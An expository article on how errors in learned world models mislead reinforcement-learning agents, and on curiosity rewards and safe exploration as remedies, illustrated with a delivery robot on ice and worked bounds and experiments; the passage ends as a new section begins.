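# Curiosity and Safe Exploration as Ways to Correct an Agent's World Model

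## How errors in a world model lead to bad actions

In machine learning, a world model is an agent's learned predictor of what will happen next, given its situation and its action. The agent can use it to test a plan before acting. Engineers build world models for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, mainly because real trials take time, cost money and sometimes break things. Where the model is wrong, the agent bases its plans on false predictions and can choose actions that turn out badly. Two groups of techniques help with this problem. Curiosity rewards an agent for going where its model predicts badly, and safe exploration limits the damage the agent can do while it learns.

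Suppose a delivery robot that carries parcels along city pavements entered service in spring and has never driven on ice. We can describe its situation in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. The *agent* is the program that steers the robot. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, the surface under its wheels and the people nearby. Cameras and wheel sensors show the agent only part of the state. An *action* is a motor command, which the agent issues ten times a second. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, say 1 while the delivery goes well and 0 once the robot lies on its side. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions.

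The *world model* takes a state and a candidate action and predicts the next state, usually as a set of possible states with a probability for each. The agent can feed that prediction back into the model with another action to predict the state after that. A sequence of future states that the model generates this way, without the agent acting in any environment, is an *imagined rollout*. *Exploration* means acting in order to find something out, as when the robot taps its brakes on an unfamiliar surface. Some papers use "world model" more broadly. For example, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) includes models of reward and of the range of tasks.

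On the first frosty morning, the robot approaches a crossing at 2 metres a second and plans to brake one metre from the kerb. On dry paving, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it would stop in about 0.35 metres. Every braking event in its data looks roughly like that, so the world model predicts a stop well short of the kerb, and the plan scores well. But on ice the coefficient is nearer 0.1, so the robot needs about 2 metres to stop and ends up a metre into the road. Nothing malfunctioned, and the policy chose sensibly based on the world model's incorrect predictions.

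In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a prediction error leads to harm. The error changes a plan's estimated cost, which changes how the agent ranks its plans and therefore which action it takes, and that action causes the harm. The action also changes what data the agent collects next. Some agents use the model when choosing an action. Others learn a policy from imagined rollouts beforehand and then act without the model, but the policy can still carry the model's errors. Many errors don't affect the agent's actions. For example, predicting the wrong colour for a passing van doesn't change the ranking of plans. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical when it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plan the agent rates as safest.

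### Where the errors gather

A world model learns from recorded experience, so it has to extrapolate when a plan relies on a combination of state and action that the data don't contain. A robot may have a million hours of video, for example, and still have no record of what hard braking does on ice.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested how closely errors follow gaps in the data. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, and compared its rollouts with the simulators. Errors concentrated in regions that the data covered thinly, especially at the edge of the visited states. In a maze it had never seen, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. In other cases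 the predicted future hardly depended on the action, or a ball that had left play in Pong teleported back. Hansen and Wang also computed three warning signals from the model itself, and on about 9,000 held-out sequences each tracked the quality of the rollouts with a rank correlation of about 0.80. They tested only in simulation and leave open whether the results carry over to real robots with noisy sensors.

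Training data can also lack some actions in otherwise familiar situations. Robots often learn from demonstrations, which mostly show tasks done properly. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot world models on action sequences that had been verified to fail. On a physical arm, 90% of the predictions for failed attempts looked like success after training on successful demonstrations alone. The figure fell to 33% when the training included failures that started from the same situations as successes. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) found a related weakness in a model trained by imitation, which had low error on the states it predicted but became brittle when the actions departed from the demonstrations. A delivery robot that learned from careful drivers would have the same problem, because its data would show the effects of gentle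 braking but include little about emergency stops.

Errors in a world model can perpetuate themselves. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues define the knowledge boundary as the edge of the region where a model's predictions are reliable. An agent that ignores this boundary may spend its exploration on places the model already predicts well, or pursue implausible futures far outside it. In both cases the new data do little to improve the model, the bad model yields a worse policy, and the worse policy collects worse data.

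Some errors have causes other than sparse data. Wang and colleagues list failures caused by late sensor readings, internal states that no longer include a hidden obstacle, and cost functions that omit the hazard. If the robot's camera cannot tell black ice from a wet patch, a winter of driving on ice will teach it only that dark, shiny pavement is sometimes slippery, and it will need a better sensor to tell them apart.

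### How small errors compound over a plan

In an imagined rollout each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an early error travels forward. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) contains a short proof of how fast the error can grow. Suppose each single prediction is off by at most ε. Suppose also that, when two starting states differ by some distance, the model's predictions from them differ by at most L times that distance. After k + 1 steps the error is at most L times the error after k steps, plus a fresh ε. Starting from zero, this gives after K steps

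error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

Suppose a model misplaces the robot by at most 1 millimetre per step, and a plan has 50 steps and lasts five seconds. If L is 0.9, so that differences shrink, the total error stays below 10 millimetres. If L is 1, the errors add up to at most 50 millimetres. If L is 1.1, the bound is 1.16 metres, so the robot could be in the road when the model predicts it is on the kerb. L is plausibly above 1 when the robot drives on ice, since a small difference in wheel angle can decide whether it grips or spins.

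These are ceilings, and real rollouts may do better, but they can also do badly. In experiments in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), error clearly exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups when the networks lacked layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals inside them. The explosions did not occur when this step was included, so part of the problem is ordinary engineering. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several other remedies, including shorter rollouts and planning that takes uncertainty into account, and concludes that none eliminates compounding error. Shorter rollouts also limit how far ahead an agent can plan. A robot that looks two seconds ahead cannot avoid a hazard that takes five seconds to arrive.

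### The simulation lemma

The model's error in estimating a policy's value matters more to the agent than its error in millimetres. The classic bound on the error in value is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model gets the rewards right and errs only about transitions. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. The highest possible value is then 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Measure the model's error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. If that distance is at most d for every state and action, then for every policy

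|predicted value − true value| ≤ γd/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. Even if a model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.001, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by almost a tenth of the full range.

The number is this large because the denominator is squared. At each step, the model can put at most 0.001 of the probability on the wrong next state, and the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 100. The loss from one step's error is therefore at most 0.1, or 0.099 after discounting. The same loss can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum over those steps multiplies it by another 100.

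Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the last step is too pessimistic. An imagined future can diverge from the real one only once, but the classic lemma keeps adding error for new divergences. They prove a bound that cannot be tightened, which is 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−d)) when the rewards are correct. For γ = 0.99, the two bounds compare as follows:

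| Error per transition (d) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

A bound of 495 is uninformative when values can't exceed 100. Even the tighter column allows a model that is 99% right about every transition to be wrong by about half the maximum value. Lobel and Parr's worst case is simple and applies to the robot. The model predicts that the robot will stay upright forever and earn 1 at every step. In reality, the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of falling into a trap, a state from which it can never get back to where it was, and it earns nothing from then on. The predicted value is 100 and the true value is 91.

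When an agent chooses its policy by planning in the model, its loss can be up to twice this error. The model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one, and the two errors add. In the worked example, the loss can reach 19.8 under the classic lemma, or about 18 under the tighter bound.

The lemma's d is a worst case over every state and action, and on ice the delivery robot's error is far above 0.001. The model is almost certain that the robot will stop when it will actually slide, so d is near 1 and the lemma gives no useful guarantee. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains another version, which averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. Errors about ice then don't affect the bound in July, when the policy encounters no ice. But the planner determines where the policy goes,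 and if the model treats ice like dry paving, the planner will readily send the robot down an icy short cut. Optimisation can make this worse by favouring plans whose value the model overestimates, a problem known as model exploitation.

The lemma bounds how much reward an agent can lose through model errors, but it does not show that this loss occurs or that model errors cause accidents. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a model that predicts one step more accurately does not always give better control, and they found few studies that trace a wrong prediction all the way to a real consequence. Bad models can produce bad actions, but no one has measured how much of the harm in deployed systems comes from them and how much comes from badly chosen goals or slow brakes.

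### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty in a prediction comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of experience removes it. For example, a robot could watch ten thousand pedestrians at a corner without learning which way the next one will turn. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as the robot's uncertainty about braking on ice, comes from a lack of data, so more experience can remove it. Exploration is useful only for reducing epistemic uncertainty, and an agent that confuses the two can waste time observing random events it will never learn to predict.

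What counts as noise depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model may be able to explain what a simpler one has to treat as noise. For example, whether the wheels slip seems random from camera images alone, but much less so with thermometer readings as well.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more experience of the same kind may never reduce an agent's epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the robot's tyres either grip on ice or do not, with even odds, and the difference never shows on dry ground. However far the robot drives on dry ground, its uncertainty about the tyres stays at exactly one bit, while a single drive on ice removes all of it. This uncertainty is epistemic because someone who knew the tyres would have none. Young also works out the case where a small share of ordinary experience is informative,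 and finds that the amount of data the agent needs is inversely proportional to that share. If one trip in ten thousand meets ice, the robot needs on the order of ten thousand trips to learn what one deliberate drive on ice would teach it.

This is the best argument for curiosity in the theory. It also shows how much depends on picking the right place to look.

### Errors the agent knows about and errors it does not

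An agent can detect an error in its world model when its uncertainty estimate is high where its predictions are bad. It can then slow down, ask for help or collect data. If the estimate is low where the predictions are bad, the agent carries on as usual. The most common estimate is *ensemble disagreement*, in which engineers train several models separately and use the spread of their predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. The models should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are missing.

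*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this in a case very close to the ice example. A simulated car's world model was trained on 1,500 trips over ordinary ground, and then a slippery zone was added in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. Ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and a safety filter that relied on it stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. This was probably because the car had covered those positions in training, so nothing in its input marked them as new. The gap between what the model predicted and what the car then observed jumped at the edge of the zone, and a filter that used this gap steered the car clear. But the gap appears only once the car is on the slippery ground, so it can trigger a correction but can't be used to decide in advance where a robot should practise.

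Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model that compresses images into an internal state. They started 50-step imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. Disagreement began high, as it should, but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts appeared to drift back toward regions that the training data had covered well, as if a robot began by imagining a slide on ice and ended by imagining dry paving. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

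Young's experiments suggest that extra training can make disagreement between networks a worse measure of epistemic uncertainty. In a noisy version of the tyre problem, with true epistemic uncertainty fixed at 0.368 (in natural units of information), the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. All eight had converged on the same hedged prediction, so their agreement did not show how much they had left to learn.

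Uncertainty estimates are still useful. Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement is informative about single steps, and that it has a good record in models that work directly with positions and speeds instead of images. Hansen and Wang's correlations of 0.80 are high for signals that need no labels. Ensembles can also err toward caution. In Cao and Bansal's simulated robot-arm task, the same kind of filter that missed the slippery zone raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled. These results suggest that agents can find many of their weak spots, and that the ones they miss tend to look familiar, as black ice does.

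### The argument under test

The case for curiosity as a safety measure runs as follows. Let the agent seek out the regions its world model predicts badly, in a simulator, in play or within safety limits, before mistakes become costly. The robot would spend a week on an ice rink in October. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Errors in the world model cause harmful actions.
2. The agent can tell where its model is weak.
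3. Visiting those regions corrects the model.
4. The agent can do this where mistakes are cheap.
5. What it learns there holds in the world.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, though each can be partly true. If the robot cannot find its weak spots, it will practise on dry paving. If the rink's ice is smoother than the street's, the robot may learn a new error and become more confident in it. Yang's proposal depends heavily on the last two premises. For tasks where real actions are expensive or dangerous, Yang wants agents to learn mostly inside a world model and act in the real world sparingly, to gather data and check results.

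The opposing view is that agents must learn by acting in the real world, where the consequences of their actions reveal their errors. On this view, simulators and practice environments cannot replace real experience, because they contain only what their builders knew to include.

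## Ways to turn curiosity into a reward

An agent that can estimate where its world model is weak also needs a reason to go there. Engineers supply one as an *intrinsic reward*, a reward the agent gives itself for learning or novelty, which they add to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

The constant η sets how much exploration counts relative to the task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) describes this as separating the goal of understanding the world from the means of achieving it. The designer writes a formula for curiosity, and the learning algorithm finds actions that score well on it. If the formula is a poor measure of learning, the agent can collect a lot of reward while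 learning little.

### Visit counts

The simplest method is to reward the agent for entering states it has rarely visited. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, common choices for the reward are 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s). With the square root, the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 on its first visit to a street corner, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth.

Counting works when there are few states. A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and dividing each range into boxes soon becomes impractical. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walker whose state and action together take 26 numbers. With ten boxes per number, the table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries. *Pseudo-counts* avoid the table by fitting a statistical model to the states the agent has seen, so that visits to similar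 states count partly as visits to a new one.

A count records how often the agent has visited a place, which is only loosely related to what its world model has learned there. The robot might learn an empty, straight street in three visits and still earn half the full bonus on the fourth. A busy junction might take a thousand visits to learn, and by then the bonus has dropped to 0.03.

### Prediction error

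Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, tied the reward to the world model itself. If f(s, a) is the state the model predicts and s′ is the state that actually follows, the agent earns the distance between them:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

The "boredom" in the title follows from the formula. As the model learns a situation, its errors shrink, the reward shrinks with them, and the policy seeks other situations. When the model outputs probabilities, the usual counterpart is *surprisal*, −log p(s′ | s, a), which is large if the model gave the actual outcome a low probability. The robot would earn a large reward by either measure the first time it braked on ice.

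Camera images cause trouble for this formula. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so its error stays high, even though the leaves make no difference to anything it does. The paper's solution is to measure the error on learned features, φ(s), instead of on pixels.

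The agent learns these features by training an *inverse model*, which takes two successive images and estimates the action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help with that estimate, so the inverse model has no incentive to encode them. A *forward model* then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the agent earns

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction. Here η only scales the reward.

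Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover both what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another vehicle, but the training only encourages them to cover what the agent controls. A cyclist coming from the left can hit the delivery robot, but the cyclist's position doesn't help predict which motor command the robot just issued. The features may therefore omit the cyclist, in which case the robot would get no reward for learning how cyclists move. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, list this as a possible drawback of such features. They also tried raw pixels, which did badly in every environment, and features from a network with fixed random weights, which did surprisingly well.

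### The noisy TV problem

A television showing static is a problem for any agent rewarded for prediction error, because no model can predict the next frame and the reward never runs out. Pathak and colleagues credit the example to Schmidhuber (2010), though Schmidhuber had described the underlying problem in 1991. With a perfect world model, the agent's average surprisal still equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will look for the most random events it can find.

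Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in their large-scale study. They added a television to a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one, and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model and random features, although some agents eventually reached the reward reliably. Inverse-model features can screen out noise the agent doesn't cause, such as moving leaves, but here the agent's own action caused the noise.

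Prediction errors can also persist when events aren't random, because the model is too small or a sensor misses relevant facts. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) describes a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that the arm could go on shaking them indefinitely. The delivery robot might similarly spend October watching a crowded market square instead of practising on the ice rink.

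A coin shows what goes wrong in numbers. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent starts out regarding every bias, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. It gives heads a probability of one half, so the first toss carries a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Part of that surprise comes from not knowing the bias. An agent that did know the bias p would still face an average surprise of

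h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which averages 0.72 bits over all the possible biases. The remaining 0.28 bits is the *expected information gain*, the amount the toss should teach the agent about the coin.

As the tosses accumulate and split evenly between heads and tails, the agent becomes confident that the bias is close to one half:

| Tosses seen so far | Surprise of the next toss (bits) | Surprise that would remain if the bias were known | Expected information gain |
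|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |

The surprisal stays at 1 bit no matter how many times the coin is tossed. The information gain falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tosses, so after a hundred tosses it is about a fortieth of its initial value. An agent rewarded for surprisal will therefore toss the coin forever, while one rewarded for information gain will soon switch to something more informative. The third column is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the last is the epistemic part.

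### Learning progress

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, replaced the size of the error with its decline. In the simplest version, the agent makes a transition, trains its model on it once, and earns the improvement:

r = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)

Here θₜ is the model before the training step, θₜ₊₁ is the model after it, and e is the error on that transition. In principle, the agent gets little or no reward for transitions the model already predicts well or will never learn to predict.

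Measuring the model's improvement on one example is unreliable. Training on a single frame of static makes the model slightly better at predicting that frame, so the agent is rewarded even though that frame will never come back. Schmidhuber's system instead used a second network, the confidence module, which learned how large the model's error tends to be in each situation. The agent's reward was the change in this network's estimate. Because the estimate draws on many visits to a situation, chance errors partly cancel.

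*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) brought learning progress to robotics under the name Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot, also described in *The Playground Experiment*, chooses the situations in which its predictions are improving fastest, which are neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. Its activities become more complex over time without anyone designing a curriculum.

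Learning progress is hard to measure with large models. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible method existed. It also gives little reward until the model starts to improve. If the robot needs fifty slides on ice before that happens, it gets almost no reward for the first forty-nine.

### Information gain

The coin's information gain generalises to a whole world model. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models θ instead of a single model, and updates it after each observation. The reward is the distance between the new beliefs and the old:

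r = KL[ p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent gets no reward for a surprising observation that doesn't change its beliefs about the world.

Computing the updated beliefs exactly is intractable for a neural network because it requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights. VIME, the method of Houthooft and colleagues, approximates these beliefs by giving each weight a mean and a standard deviation instead of a fixed value, and training adjusts both. The divergence between the old and new beliefs then has a simple formula, and the agent receives that divergence, divided by a typical value from recent experience, as a reward. To simplify the computation, the approximation assumes, incorrectly, that the uncertainty in each weight is independent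 of the others.

*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports an experiment that replaced VIME's distribution, which treats the model's weights as independent, with a richer one and left the policy learning unchanged. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks, which the paper attributes to the better estimate of uncertainty. So even an agent with the right formula for its curiosity reward explores less well if it estimates its own uncertainty crudely.

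Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, work out the theory without approximations. Their agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and explores more when it expects to learn more. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so its exploration fades away as it learns. The result requires the true environment to be one the agent considers possible. That assumption is mild when the agent considers every computable environment, but such an agent would need far too much computation to build. A practical agent considers far fewer environments, and the true one may not be among them.

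Cohen and colleagues also prove a useful identity. The expected information gain from a course of action equals the average divergence between what each hypothesis predicts and what the weighted mixture of all of them predicts:

expected gain = Σ w(ν) × KL[ predictions of ν ‖ predictions of the mixture ]

where w(ν) is the agent's current belief in hypothesis ν. In other words, an observation is worth making to the extent that the live hypotheses disagree about it. An agent can therefore estimate information gain by comparing predictions, without first computing how its beliefs would change.

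### Ensemble disagreement

Pathak and colleagues built a practical version of this in 2019. They train five forward models that start from different random weights, each on its own random resample of the agent's data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is the mean of the five predictions. It should be high where data are missing, because nothing has pulled the predictions together there.

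Randomness in the world doesn't keep this reward high. Suppose each model estimates the chance of heads from a resample of a hundred evenly split tosses. A model that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, since the outcome is always 0 or 1. But the variance of the models' estimates is only about 0.25/100 = 0.0025, and it keeps falling with more tosses. As the models converge on the same average, the reward fades and the agent stops seeking out the coin.

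The formula also doesn't use s′, the state that actually follows. Prediction error and learning progress can only be calculated after the agent has acted, so the robot would have to slide on the ice to learn that sliding is informative. With an ensemble, it can stand still and compare the five predictions for hard braking. Disagreement is therefore attractive for safety, because the agent can choose where to practise before it takes any risk. Pathak and colleagues used the same property for efficiency, adjusting the policy directly to increase disagreement, though only over short horizons.

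The drawbacks are that the agent must train and run several models, and that the variance is informative only if the models differ in situations they have not yet learned to predict.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty with a prediction task that has nothing to do with the world's dynamics. They take a *target* network g with random weights and never train it. A second network, the *predictor* ĝ, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations x that the agent collects. The reward is its remaining error:

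r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The predictor does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit it had trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" distinguishes four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and a failure of the training process. Only the first is a good reason to explore. The paper's method trains a predictor to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network. This removes the second cause, because the same observation always produces the same output. It also removes the third if the predictor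 is at least as powerful as the fixed network.

But the observations can still be random. If x is a frame of television static, the target's output for that frame is fixed, but every frame is new to the predictor. The experiment described below shows how severe this problem can be. The reward also measures how unfamiliar an observation is, not whether the world model predicts its consequences. An agent therefore gets little reward for visiting pavement that looks familiar but has unfamiliar friction.

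A smaller problem is that, with a single random target, states the agent has visited equally often can earn different rewards. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reduces these differences by using several random targets. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) instead draws the target's output from a normal distribution. It assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which is not strictly true of similar states.

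### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from what the agent's designer actually wants, which is a model that is accurate on everything the agent has encountered. Their ideal reward looks beyond the latest transition. After each training step, the agent would re-test the model on every transition i in its history and earn the total improvement:

rₜ = Σ (over all i ≤ t) [ eᵢ(θₜ) − eᵢ(θₜ₊₁) ]

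This gives the agent credit when experience in one place improves predictions elsewhere, and penalizes it when new training makes the model worse at something it had already learned. But it takes too much computation, because at step 35,000 the agent would have to re-test 35,000 transitions to calculate one reward.

Most of the terms cancel when the agent adds up its rewards over a whole run. Suppose the model's error at a street corner is 5 when the robot visits it, and then falls to 4, 2 and 1 over the next three training steps. The improvements are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, and this is just the first error minus the last. The same holds for every transition, so the total over a run of T steps is

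Σ (over all t) [ eₜ(θₜ) − eₜ(θ_T₊₁) ]

Each visit contributes the error at that time minus the error remaining at the end of training. This step is exact as long as the agent doesn't discount later rewards.

The agent can't know the final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang make two approximations. They replace the model at the end of the run with a fully trained one, and the error on one particular outcome with the average over all the outcomes that could have followed. The result is

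r = current error − noise floor

where the noise floor is the average error that would remain however long this model trained. For a television showing static, the two terms become equal and the reward goes to zero. For a predictable street corner, the floor is zero and the agent earns the whole error.

A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate the floor. At each step the agent:

1. measures the model's error on the new transition;
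2. trains the model on that transition;
3. measures the error again and trains the critic to predict this second figure;
4. subtracts the critic's estimate from the first error, and uses the result as the reward.

The critic's task is easier than the world model's, because it only has to learn how hard each transition is to predict. It can therefore learn that static is unpredictable long before the world model has learned everything else. Schmidhuber's confidence module also learned to estimate the model's error, but his agent's reward was the change in that estimate, whereas here the reward is the current error minus the estimate.

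Two older rewards are special cases that use cruder estimates of the floor. Setting the floor to zero gives raw prediction error, which is correct only in a world without randomness. The feature-space reward of Pathak and colleagues also sets the floor to zero, because it measures error differently but subtracts nothing from it. Setting the floor to the error after one training step gives the simple version of learning progress.

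If the critic underestimates the floor for a noisy place, the agent keeps earning reward there and returns, which gives the critic more data to correct itself. Bhaskara and Wang point out this advantage, but they don't discuss what happens when the critic overestimates the floor for a place that is hard but learnable. The reward there is then close to zero, so the agent has little reason to go back and discover the mistake. This could happen with ice if the model learns it slowly. The floor also includes any error that a limited model can't remove, so the critic would steer the robot away from black ice that its camera can't distinguish from a puddle. This uses training time efficiently, but the black ice remains a hazard.

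### A test on a 30 × 30 grid

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea in a world of 900 cells. Each cell shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The picture in each cell is fixed in the left half of the world, while cells in the right half show a new random picture on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time, while its model learns to predict the picture at each location. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the left half, the only part it could learn. They repeated this with five random seeds.

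| Source of the reward | Final error (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| True noise floor, supplied by the researchers | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table as critic | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's location | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 53% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 43% |
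| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 59% |
| Random network distillation on the picture | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | 0% |

The agent rewarded for raw prediction error ended up with a model no better than guessing grey for every pixel, which would give an error of about 7.07. It moved to the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there. Random network distillation failed in the same way when its input was the picture, but did much better when its input was the agent's location.

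Four of the curiosity rewards did worse than moving at random. The best rival to Curiosity-Critic beat random movement only narrowly and lost to it on three of the five seeds. Bhaskara and Wang explain that random movement has an advantage here because no walls separate the starting point from the learnable half. They expect it to do much worse in a maze. Still, an engineer who added a curiosity reward to this agent without checking it would probably have made the world model worse.

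The visit-count agent's result is puzzling. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its high error to the time it spent on random cells, but in the final stretch it spent less time on them than the randomly moving agent did, and its error was still more than twice as high. The lookup-table version of Curiosity-Critic did very well while spending only a third of its final steps in the learnable half. Time spent in the learnable half evidently doesn't fully explain the error, and how an agent distributes its visits within that half may matter as much.

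A grid world is a small test. The agent's moves always succeed, and the model predicts a picture at a known location rather than the consequences of an action. The learning-progress reward in the comparison is the simple one-step version rather than Schmidhuber's full system with its confidence module. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles and VIME to compare only rewards that need one world model, so the experiment doesn't show how Curiosity-Critic would perform against methods designed to ignore noise. They name physics simulators and video games as the next step.

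### When the models agree and are wrong

The second premise of the safety argument was that the agent can tell where its model is weak. To choose where to practise before taking a risk, the agent has to estimate this weakness in advance, so disagreement and expected information gain are better suited than rewards based on observed errors. The estimate also has to be reliable far from the data, where the agent has had no chance to check it.

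A standard decomposition shows what an ensemble can miss. For models trained in the same way, the expected squared error of one model's prediction is

noise + variance + bias²

*Noise* is the randomness in the world, *variance* is the scatter of the models' predictions around their own average, and *bias* is the gap between that average and the true average outcome. Ensemble disagreement measures only the variance. It solves the noisy TV problem because it does not include the noise, but it does not include the bias either.

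Suppose the delivery robot has five models, all trained on dry paving, and uses each to predict how far it will travel if it brakes from 2 metres a second on a patch of ice. The predictions are 0.33, 0.34, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.36 metres. Their variance is about 0.0001 square metres, so the robot earns almost no reward for investigating. The true distance is about 2 metres, so the squared error of the average prediction is about 2.7 square metres, roughly 26,000 times the variance.

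The models can share a bias because they have the same architecture, training objective and sensors, and resampling the data gives each model a different selection of dry-weather stops but no icy ones. Pathak and colleagues argue that in unexplored regions all the models will have high errors and will therefore disagree, but models with high errors can still agree. The researchers also expect agreement to carry over to unseen states that resemble familiar ones. This helps when the resemblance is real, but when it is misleading, the models will confidently make the same mistake, as happened in Cao and Bansal's simulated slippery zone.

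Other measures depend on similar assumptions. Burda and colleagues show that the error in random network distillation can be interpreted as the variance of an ensemble, but only if the ensemble is unbiased. Information gain is zero when all the hypotheses the agent considers make the same prediction, even if they are all false.

One partial remedy is to build differences into the ensemble's members. Burda and colleagues describe a method by Osband and colleagues (2018) in which each member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one. Training cancels out the random part where there are data and leaves it in place elsewhere, so the members' predictions tend to keep differing in unfamiliar situations. This helps when the robot's sensor readings differ from those in its training data. When they don't, the ensemble needs members built on different assumptions about the physics, so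 that at least one predicts a long slide on dark, shiny paving before the robot has ever experienced one.

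## Whether curiosity makes a world model more accurate

The third premise of the safety argument is that an agent will correct its world model by visiting the regions the model predicts badly. Papers on curiosity support this claim with three kinds of result, often without distinguishing them: the agent reached more states, it scored higher on a task, or its model predicted unseen transitions more accurately. Only more accurate predictions show directly that the model improved.

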